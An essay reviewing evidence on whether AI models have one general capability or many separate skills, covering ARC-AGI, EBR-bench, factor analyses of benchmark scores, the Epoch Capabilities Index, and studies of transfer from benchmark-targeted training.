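ARC Prize reports the cost of each result beside the score to show how efficiently a system solves the puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, estimates that a person's time costs $0.30 to $0.60 per grid puzzle and that AI systems need 10 to 100 times as much for comparable performance. But some cheaper models come close, such as Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which solved 84.7% of ARC-AGI-1 for $0.17 a puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, the last gains of 2025 were expensive. Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 a puzzle, while Poetiq's system scored 16 points higher for $30 a puzzle.

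Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817, or about $342 per game across 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, but many of those attempts failed. More reasoning sometimes reduced the total cost. With the standard scaffold, Astra's run at the maximum reasoning setting cost $26,098, while its run with no reasoning cost $49,791 and scored much lower.

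Cost per task is only a partial measure of efficiency. It leaves out the cost of training, so a model trained on thousands of similar puzzles can look efficient on the test. It also changes with the prices that companies charge. Counting actions avoids the pricing problem but still leaves out training.

### ARC-style puzzles in training data

The foundation believes that developers' models have practised on such puzzles, intentionally or not. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. The foundation concludes that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC-AGI material.

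Keeping the test puzzles private doesn't prevent this kind of preparation. A developer can have a model write and solve new puzzles in the same style, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of puzzles, few types of rule would be unfamiliar to it. The colours show that Gemini had encountered ARC-AGI material, but the format had been public for years, so the material could have come from web pages. The colours don't show how much of Gemini's score depended on practice.

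A similar doubt applies to Opus 5's jump to 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize credited better logical reasoning, while The Decoder noted that Anthropic could have trained the model on similar games once the format was public. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test of puzzle games, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of that genre, though his test cannot identify the training data Anthropic used.

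### What the series shows about general ability

On the separate-skills account, the three versions of ARC-AGI look like three skills acquired one at a time. Success on one version did not carry over to the next, and scores rose only after developers had seen the new format. The foundation took a similar view in March 2026, writing that reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of a field and an exact way to check answers, and that they remain "bound to task-specific training".

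On the common-ability account, developers gradually improved a general ability to reason, and each version of ARC-AGI required more of it. This explains why most of the methods that worked were general. Long reasoning also helped with mathematics and programming, and context management helps with any long task. The account also fits the increasing speed of progress. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3's breakthrough, models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within about sixteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months.

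The low scores at each release are weaker evidence for separate skills than they seem. The designers wanted every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so they looked for whatever current systems did worst. Scores on a new version would start low even if general ability were rising steadily. The fast gains in score are equally ambiguous, since developers may have become quicker at producing practice data.

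Astra's result is the best evidence in the series for a general ability. It played games whose mechanics differ from those of the public ones, and with the adapter it used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. To rule out practice on similar games as the explanation, a developer would have to train a comparable model without any such material and test it on the same private set. If that model did nearly as well, the transferred share would be high, which would strongly support the common-ability account.

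OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize did not call the model AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike open-ended real-world problems. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, so people are again deciding what the next benchmark should measure.

### EBR-bench: learning through practice

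Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models improve through practice at a longer game. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. One playthrough of the test segment takes an experienced person two to four hours. A model plays the segment many times and can keep notes, but only its last few playthroughs count toward its score, which has a maximum of 21 objectives.

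Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's score of 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not learn to deal with the threats around them before chasing objectives. As a result, they lost 2.1 cards a round to damage and got about 7.7 rounds a day, while an expert loses about 0.6 cards and gets about 15 rounds. The models also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, although a strong deck can score twice as many points as a weak one. A written guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives,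 though a more detailed guide later helped more.

Epoch AI took these results as evidence that AI systems remain fairly limited by their training data. That fits the separate-skills account, but an outside audit found that the setup might hide some ability to learn. The models' only memory between games was their notes and compacted summaries, and the notes were often full of irrelevant anecdotes or contradicted themselves. Epoch AI chose not to make the models reorganise their notes because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

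Later models did learn from practice. Epoch AI measures this by subtracting a model's best score without practice from its best score after eight practice games. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October it was 5 objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting and between 2 and 3 for other leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Astra's scores also rose sharply, but largely because it found a card that let it bypass much of the game's strategy. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card so that the benchmark measures broad skill at the game rather than whether a player finds one trick.

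These gains suggest that learning from practice has started to improve along with other abilities, as the common-ability account predicts. But they are still modest, given that some of the same models can play the game many times with the full rulebook available. Before September, Epoch AI gave some models 18 playthroughs instead of 10, and the extra practice made little difference.

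## Why one number predicts most benchmark scores

ARC-AGI and EBR-bench each test one kind of ability. Researchers also look for general capability by comparing many models across many benchmarks. They find that a model's score on one benchmark predicts its scores on most others so closely that a single number per model reproduces much of the data. A common ability would explain this, but so would separate skills if developers improve all of them with every release.

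### Finding the main dimension

Suppose a developer releases three models. Every year it pays mathematicians to write maths problems and programmers to write coding exercises, all for training. Training on one set doesn't improve a model's performance in the other subject.

| Model | Release year | Maths score | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20% | 30% |
| B | 2024 | 45% | 45% |
| C | 2025 | 60% | 70% |

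On a plot with maths scores on one axis and coding scores on the other, the points for the three models lie close to a rising line. Principal component analysis (PCA) puts the benchmarks on a common scale and then finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, called the first component. The second component is at right angles to the first and covers the remaining spread.

The correlation between the two scores is 0.96. With two benchmarks, the first component accounts for (1 + 0.96)/2, or 98%, of the variance (the total spread of the scores). A model's position along the line is enough to estimate both scores closely, even though the developer paid for the two skills separately.

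The two scores are positively correlated because both trend upward with release date, by 20 points a year. Subtracting these trends removes the positive correlation. Model B is then 3.3 points above expectation in maths and 3.3 points below it in coding, while A and C deviate slightly in the opposite directions. Three models are too few to learn anything from these remaining differences, but researchers can make the same adjustment with hundreds.

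Factor analysis is a related method that splits the variation in each benchmark's scores into a part it shares with other benchmarks and a part of its own, such as the effect of an unusual question format. With a single factor, the model is:

score on benchmark j = λ(j) · f + e(j)

Here f is the model's level on the common factor, λ(j) is the benchmark's loading, or how strongly its scores depend on the factor, and e(j) is everything else that affects the score. On standardised scores, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If one factor can reproduce all the correlations, no second factor is needed. PCA does not separate shared variation from the rest, so its first component also includes some variation specific to individual benchmarks.

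Both methods need a rule for how many dimensions to keep. In parallel analysis, researchers generate random tables of the same size and keep only the dimensions that account for more variance than the corresponding ones in the random data. This rules out chance patterns but not a shared rise in scores over time.

### Epoch AI's correlations and the Claude dimension

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, which it sorted into maths, coding, reasoning and other. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (In its notes on the analysis, Epoch AI counts 15 benchmarks and swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.) A coding benchmark therefore predicts a model's rank in maths almost as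 well as another maths benchmark does.

Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, which makes their correlations very uncertain. Release dates also push some benchmarks' correlations up more than others'. METR's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its scores have more room to diverge from those on other benchmarks.

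Epoch AI's principal component analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, with missing scores estimated from similar models. The first component captured about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The estimated scores may make the data look more regular than it is, but no other component captured nearly as much variance.

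The second component was near the limit of what random data could produce. It had positive weights for agentic benchmarks such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights for the video benchmark VideoMME (−0.35) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The five highest scorers on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

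Epoch AI considers this weak evidence for separate skills. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. Under the strictest common-ability account, a developer can only make a model better or worse at everything, so there should be no Claude dimension. A looser version, with one general ability and some specialisation, easily allows for one. The five Claude models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, so the pattern may not hold for later ones.

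### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Because a single dimension fits benchmark scores so well, Epoch AI publishes one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It follows *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces this approach to item response theory, which testing experts developed to compare students who had taken different exams. AI researchers have the same problem, since models from 2023 and 2026 have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks.

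In its basic form, with no allowance for lucky guesses, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Take two invented benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, an easy one with a difficulty of 130 and a hard one with a difficulty of 150:

| Capability of the model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
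|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |

A model that scores 73% on the easy benchmark and another that scores 27% on the hard one both have a capability of 140. The easy benchmark is closer to saturation, so a rise in capability from 150 to 160 adds only 7 points on it, compared with 23 on the hard one.

The calculation that Epoch AI described in late 2025 used scores from about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. It found the capability of each model, and the difficulty and slope of each benchmark, that best reproduced those scores. When some models have been tested on two benchmarks, their scores show how much harder one is than the other, so a model tested only on the first can be compared with a model tested only on the second.

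Epoch AI sets the index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Each model needs at least four benchmark scores to be included. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. New data can slightly change older models' scores because Epoch AI fits all the data together.

Epoch AI reports that the index predicts models' actual scores very well. This makes it a useful summary, but it is not evidence of a single ability, because the formula represents each model's capability with a single number, whatever produced the scores. A highly specialised model can score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch AI calls the single-number assumption over-simplified and also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity.

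Epoch AI also hopes to use the approach to detect when AI systems are speeding up AI research. In simulated data, the approach could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. In real data, faster progress might mean that models had begun to improve their successors, but it could also mean that developers had bought more training data for many skills at once.

### Zhu's adjustment for release date

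*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) removes the effect of release dates to see how much of the common dimension is left. It uses scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The data cover 421 model configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks, after excluding those with too few scores. The main tests use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

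Four of the benchmarks imitate paid or practical work: GDPval, which covers professional tasks; Terminal-Bench v2.1; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, in which agents use tools. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

Parallel analysis supported just one factor. The first component accounted for as much variance as 9.53 average benchmarks out of 12, far above the random-data threshold of 1.79, while the second accounted for 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. A single factor holds all the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, although none of the usual rules recommended three. The first held 74.5% of the common variance.

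Models' release dates explained about half the variation in their levels on this factor. Zhu then fitted a straight-line trend over time to each benchmark and repeated the factor analysis on the differences from those trends. The first factor's share of the variation in scores fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, so a shared trend over time accounts for part of the factor but not all of it.

The 95% interval for this drop of 14.9 percentage points runs from −5.3 to +32.7, which includes zero, so the adjustment may not have reduced the factor's share at all. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points before the analysis and reports the test as failed. When the data had one row for each of 89 models instead of one for each reasoning setting, the drop was 24.1 points, from a higher starting share of 90.2%. The size of the date effect depends a good deal on how one counts models, but a large first factor remained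 in both versions.

### Whether several factors predict better than one

Zhu also asked whether the benchmarks of practical work measure something that the others miss. These benchmarks did not form their own factor under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance. They did group together in the three-factor version, but a knowledge benchmark that penalises invented answers loaded more heavily on that factor than two of them did. The three factors were also strongly correlated, so the grouping is weak evidence for a separate ability to do practical work.

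In a second test, Zhu left out one benchmark and predicted models' scores on it from a summary of their scores on the other eleven. To keep the test fair, Zhu fitted the relationship on four fifths of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. The simpler summary was the average of the eleven scores, and the richer one was the model's level on each of the three factors.

| Information used to predict a practical-work score | Share of variation explained |
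|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 45.9% |
| Average of the other scores | 77.1% |
| First of the three factors alone | 11.0% |
| All three factors | 80.8% |

One average predicted most of the variation. Three factors did slightly better, reducing squared error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055). They also did better on average for the other eight benchmarks, so the improvement was not specific to practical work. The first factor alone predicted poorly, so its 74.5% share does not measure how much a single score can predict.

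This advantage appeared only with linear methods, which add up weighted inputs. When Zhu used two decision-tree methods, which split the models into groups by their scores, the single average predicted better on all four benchmarks. The tree methods were less accurate overall and had only 96 configurations to learn from, so Zhu gives more weight to the linear results. Even so, the evidence for several dimensions is a small gain that depends on the method.

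The test is also easier than it may sound, because when Zhu left out GDPval, the other three benchmarks of practical work were still among the eleven. Leaving out all four at once would have tested whether academic scores predict practical ones, but Zhu did not do this. Three factors explained 88% of the variation in GDPval scores, but some predictions were far off. Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored more than a standard deviation higher than predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored much lower than predicted.

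### Model size as another common cause

Model size, like release date, could raise many scores together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined its effect in a much larger sample of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. The models were scored on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of short language and reasoning problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Two tasks that involve looking up facts in structured lists had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, while a task about sports and one about working out who is lying had a correlation of 0.11.

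A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the common variance. The number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model's network, explained about 47% of the variation in that factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task's scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for only part of what the tasks have in common.

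Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory. In its preferred model, which adjusts for size and allows for S-shaped score curves, the dominant factor splits into three that explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But the version with S-shaped curves and no adjustment for size gives almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curves, rather than the adjustment, seem to have broken up the factor. Zhu made a similar transformation, but the first factor's share rose to 91.8%. The two data sets and procedures differ in several ways, but the contrast shows that one percentage from a factor analysis is weak evidence for or against a general factor.

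Kearns's model also had a lower average error than PCA (1.16 against 1.47) when predicting tasks left out of the fit, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Kearns does not claim that the factors cause the scores.

Adjusting for size and release date is awkward in any case. If a developer enlarges a model, trains it on ordinary text and its scores rise in every subject, one change has improved many skills, as the common-ability account predicts. Adjusting for size would remove that gain. Release date is just as ambiguous, because later models benefit from both better general methods and larger specialised datasets.

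A correlation that remains after both adjustments does not prove a common ability either. Two models of the same size and date can come from developers with very different budgets, and the richer developer can buy more training in every skill.

### How the result depends on what researchers sample

The ADeLe Team, which proposes a different way to measure AI abilities, objects to factor analysis of benchmark scores altogether. Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between models, so an ability that nearly all models in a sample have, or nearly all lack, does not appear as a factor. For example, most benchmarks require grammar, but it would not appear as a factor because every leading model can write grammatical English.

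The choice of tests matters in the same way, because a sample made up largely of maths and reasoning benchmarks cannot reveal an ability that none of them requires. Psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests for people, and human abilities have a fairly stable structure, whereas the population of AI models changes every few months. The ADeLe Team blames these problems for the conflicting results so far. One study of language models found three factors, another found one, and Epoch AI found two components. Zhu cites an analysis that found eight.

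A relationship learned from one generation of models can also fail for the next. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method that predicts how models will do on harder problems by having a language model compare their solutions to easy ones. With models from late 2024 as its reference, the method badly underestimated how well the first reasoning models would do in maths. Its mean squared error was 6.20 for those models and 0.24 for ordinary models from the same period.

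Adding people to the sample changes the number of dimensions too. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse. No single scale can fit both patterns. An extension of Epoch AI's approach gives each model and each group of people four ability scores, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicts missing scores much better than a single scale does.

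The four abilities are less certain than the need for more than one. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until two assumptions were added to the statistical model. One is that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. The other is that each new release in a family of AI models tends to improve on the last, which assumes some of the shared rise over time that is in question.

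### Ability scales fixed in advance

The ADeLe Team instead defines the abilities before looking at any scores. It uses 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of various sciences, and the time a task would take a person. A written guide describes how to rate each question by how much of each ability it requires. The team then estimates a model's level on each scale from how its success rate falls as the requirement rises. Adding new models to the comparison can change the ECI's scale, but it does not change the ADeLe scales.

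The team also used the ratings to check construct validity, comparing the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with those that their questions require. By its measure of validity, no benchmark exceeded 40%, and nine scored 0%. If benchmarks with different names require many of the same abilities, that alone will make their scores correlate.

To test the scales, the team predicted whether each of 15 models would answer particular questions correctly. It scored the predictions by how often they gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and from 0.73 to 0.85 on new tasks. The modest decline suggests the scales capture something that carries over between tasks. But the models date from early 2025 or before, and the team says the scales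 need extending for newer models and agents.

Fixed scales make it possible to see whether a model improved in one area or in all 18, but they don't identify the cause.

### What an experiment would have to change

Zhu points out that strong positive correlations are equally consistent with one capability and with several that improve together. More models and benchmarks would make the correlations more precise but wouldn't resolve this ambiguity. A leaderboard shows only finished models, not what each kind of training contributed.

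An experiment could separate the causes by training several copies of one model, each on a single subject and with the same amount of computing power. The copies would have the same size, starting date and computing power, so none of these could explain why one improved more than another. Researchers would test every copy in every subject, using benchmarks chosen beforehand.

One more copy of the model should receive the same amount of training on ordinary text, because any extra training might raise scores a little. Comparing the maths-trained copy with this one would account for that effect. The maths-trained copy might also do better in law only because it had learned to give answers in the expected format, which varying the answer format in the tests would help to detect.

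The experiment would yield a transferred share for each pair of subjects in each direction. These shares could support different accounts for different pairs. If they were high between maths and coding but low between coding and law, for example, a single index would overstate how much work in one subject contributes to the others.

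## Models trained to do well on one benchmark

Before the current generation of language models existed, image recognition researchers disagreed about whether progress on one benchmark carried over to others. They had competed for years on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues found a very strong positive correlation between networks' scores on ImageNet and their scores on other image datasets. In 2023, Fang and colleagues tested networks on images collected for practical purposes, such as satellite pictures and wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. On several of these datasets, networks with higher ImageNet scores did not consistently do better. The results may differ because the other datasets in the 2019 study resembled ImageNet more closely.

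Both studies compared finished networks, so they have the same weakness as correlations between language benchmarks. A clearer test is to train one model towards a single benchmark and test it on others before and after, because only the training changes. If the other scores don't change, that training has added a separate skill.

### Seven models tuned for SWE-bench

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for software in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. Most of them work at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. They tested seven public models that other teams had tuned for SWE-bench, mostly by training them on records of agents fixing reported bugs. The test tasks were new and came from Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Any gain in general programming ability should be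 easy to detect on code so close to the benchmark.

Each of the three Django tasks uses 359 methods, which are short functions inside larger programs:

- In generation, the model reads a description of a method and the rest of the file, and writes the method.
- In completion, it sees the file up to the middle of a method and writes the remainder.
- In repair, it gets a file with one broken method and the error report from the failing tests, and must find and fix the method.

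An answer counted as correct only if it passed every Django test that depends on the method. The fourth benchmark was LiveCodeBench, with 341 self-contained programming problems. The models had one attempt at each task and no scaffold. The table shows each tuned model's change from its own base model, in percentage points.

| Tuned model | SWE-bench | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
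|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

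SWE-bench scores rose by 13 to 33 points, but scores fell in 18 of the 28 other comparisons. Generation scores rose slightly for six of the seven models. Repair scores fell for six, even though repair is the Django task most like SWE-bench.

Some declines are due more to how the answers were formatted than to their content. SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its code in the tags that an agent scaffold expects, so the test program could not run it. Across all seven models and the three Django tasks, 47% of newly failed answers had formatting or parsing errors, while the rest contained real mistakes. Only SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B sometimes failed to follow instructions. Without them, 11 of 20 comparisons are declines, and the average change is about −1 point. The other five models gained an average of 26 points on SWE-bench. The evidence that tuning failed to help on other tasks is therefore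 stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

A further test suggests that much of the SWE-bench gain from tuning may be skill at operating an agent scaffold. Shibaev and colleagues gave the generation task to SWE-agent-LM-32B and its base model. Inside a scaffold with a limit of ten steps, the tuned model solved 39.6% and the base model 8.6%. Without the scaffold, they solved 66.6% and 64.1%. A scaffold can also change while the model stays fixed, as it does in agents that rewrite their own code.

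### Training on one Django task at a time

Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned two base models themselves, on one Django task at a time. The larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, changed as follows:

| Training task | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | +7.0 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| Completion | +2.0 | +14.5 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| Repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | +8.9 | −2.6 |

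Repair training raised the generation score by 5.0 points and generation training raised it by 7.0, so the share transferred from repair to generation is 71%. The share transferred from generation to repair is −51%, because generation training lowered the repair score. Across both model sizes, scores fell in 13 of 18 comparisons on tasks other than the one trained.

*Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason why narrow practice helps so little. The researchers identified the parameters in a small model that mattered most for each of ten abilities, such as deduction or recalling a passage, then switched them off, about 1% of the parameters in certain layers at a time. Benchmarks that involve writing code depended on the broadest mix of abilities. Practice that strengthens only one or two of those abilities would do little for the others.

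The JetBrains results come from small open models, and each test was run only once. Differences of a point or two could be chance, since one point on a Django task is fewer than four methods. The team used an ordinary fine-tuning recipe and did not try to get the best possible result. The experiments also don't cover what happens when a large developer trains a model on many subjects together. GPT-5, for example, beat GPT-4.1 on all three Django tasks, scoring 79.7% against 61.8% on repair. Shibaev and colleagues accept that simultaneous gains on many benchmarks are stronger evidence of general progress than a gain on SWE-bench alone.

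### Choosing pre-training text to match benchmarks

Developers can also steer a model towards benchmarks when they choose the text for pre-training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that does this openly. It converts benchmark questions and 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. It then ranks the documents by their similarity to each question, and a document's score is its best rank for any question. A simple classifier learns to recognise high-scoring documents and then filters the whole collection, usually keeping the top 10%. The questions come from the benchmarks' training sets wherever these exist, and never from the test questions used to evaluate models.

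Choosing training text to match one benchmark produced a model with narrow skills. A model trained on text chosen to resemble MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, scored 53.0% on MMLU. The same kind of model scored only 28.7% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, when its text was chosen for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Some gains carried over between related benchmarks, as text chosen for school science questions raised the MMLU score to about 48%. But half of the ten models trained this way, each for a different benchmark, had a lower average over all ten benchmarks than a model trained on unfiltered text.

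Targeting many benchmarks did improve scores on benchmarks that weren't targeted. The researchers chose training text to resemble up to 39 other benchmarks and tested the models on the original ten, which they had held out. Scores stayed roughly flat as the number of targets went from one to five, then rose steadily. With all 39, the average on the held-out ten was 60.9%, compared with 56.0% for unfiltered text and 62.3% for text chosen for those ten directly. Targeting the other 39 therefore produced 78% of the gain from targeting the ten directly (4.9 of 6.3 points). In runs with ten times as much text, that share was 53% for one collection of web documents and 65% for another.

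Targeting the ten standard benchmarks did not carry over as well to the other 39. The resulting model was the best on the ten but came third on the rest, behind a model whose developers had used a general filter for text quality. The ten benchmarks covered knowledge, common sense and reading, but they were apparently not varied enough to represent general ability.

These results support the idea that training for a sufficiently varied set of benchmarks can produce broad skill. They also suggest that a developer who moves through successive benchmarks should keep training for the earlier ones instead of replacing each with the next. But variety may not be the only explanation. Text chosen to resemble a single dataset of maths questions gave a held-out average of 60.4%, almost as high as with all 39 benchmarks. The models were also small, and most of the tests were short questions, so the study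 provides little evidence about long tasks done by agents.

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples

Transfer may also depend on the post-training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* compares more than 20 published models that do well at maths, and reports that gains in maths spread to other subjects more consistently with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning on examples. Because those models also differed in other ways, the researchers ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, while another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

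| Test | Before training | Fine-tuned on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Both methods taught maths, but only reinforcement learning also improved programming and preserved the ability to follow instructions. The study gives the copy trained with reinforcement learning a Transferability Index of 79.6% for other reasoning tasks. The index falls to about 15% without the planning test, ACPBench, on which the model started at only 10.7%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later reported a score of 54.3% on ACPBench for the same base model before any training. Much of the gain on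 that test may therefore have come from the way it was set up, for instance if the scoring program could not read the form of the untrained model's answers.

Reinforcement learning also did better in several later experiments. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that its gains carried over to varied subjects in two smaller models, while fine-tuning on the same data sometimes caused forgetting. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on correct proofs of artificial logic problems taught the logic task but did not help elsewhere. Reinforcement learning did help elsewhere, but only when the reward depended on whether the answer was correct, so the improvement did not come from additional training alone. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) is less favourable. It reports that reinforcement learning on maths damaged other skills less than fine-tuning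 did, but that the gains outside maths were limited.

### When fine-tuning on examples does transfer

Fine-tuning on one subject may seem to transfer worse than it does because researchers stop training too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the examples, they saw the usual weak transfer, but over eight passes, scores on several other subjects fell, then recovered and ended higher than they started. Programming scores rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and graduate-level science scores from 44.1% to 63.3%.

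They also trained a copy on coding examples under the same schedule, which makes it possible to calculate transferred shares between two subjects:

| Training subject | Test | Gain from this training | Gain from direct training | Transferred share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | LiveCodeBench | 17.6 points | 29.4 points | 60% |
| Coding | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 45.6 points | 51.3 points | 89% |

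These shares are far higher than most of those between the Django tasks, even though the Django tasks use the same programming language and codebase. A likely reason is that the maths and coding examples contained long reasoning. When Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning from the maths examples and kept the short solutions, programming rose only to 40.3%. Examples from a simple arithmetic game, with the reasoning included, raised programming to 43.8% and science to 53.0%. Habits such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach seem to have carried over more than knowledge of maths.

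This is good evidence for a common ability, but the gain may be hard to repeat because a base model can learn to reason at length only once. Training on the next subject may then improve other subjects less. The result also required good solutions and a capable model. With solutions of uneven quality, the programming score fell to 20.4%, and weaker models mostly learned to write longer answers. Even the successful training made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also finds evidence on both sides and suggests that poor transfer may come from unfavourable training conditions.

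### Why reinforcement learning helps some tasks and harms others

Cheng and colleagues found that gains from reinforcement learning do not transfer reliably either. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same maths problems. Qwen improved on 8 of 14 tests outside maths and Gemma on only 4. Gemma had already been through post-training and gained less than five points on any maths test, so it had little improvement to transfer. This fits the possibility that the largest transfers happen early in post-training.

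To find out what training had changed, the researchers compared 16 answers from Qwen before training with 16 after it, on each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers. The original model may still have been able to produce such a strategy, with low probability.

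They explain the mixed results with a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours the strategies that earn rewards on the training problems, and this preference carries over to new problems that the model represents in a similar way. In the limiting case:

chance of a valid strategy after training = P(favoured and valid) / P(favoured)

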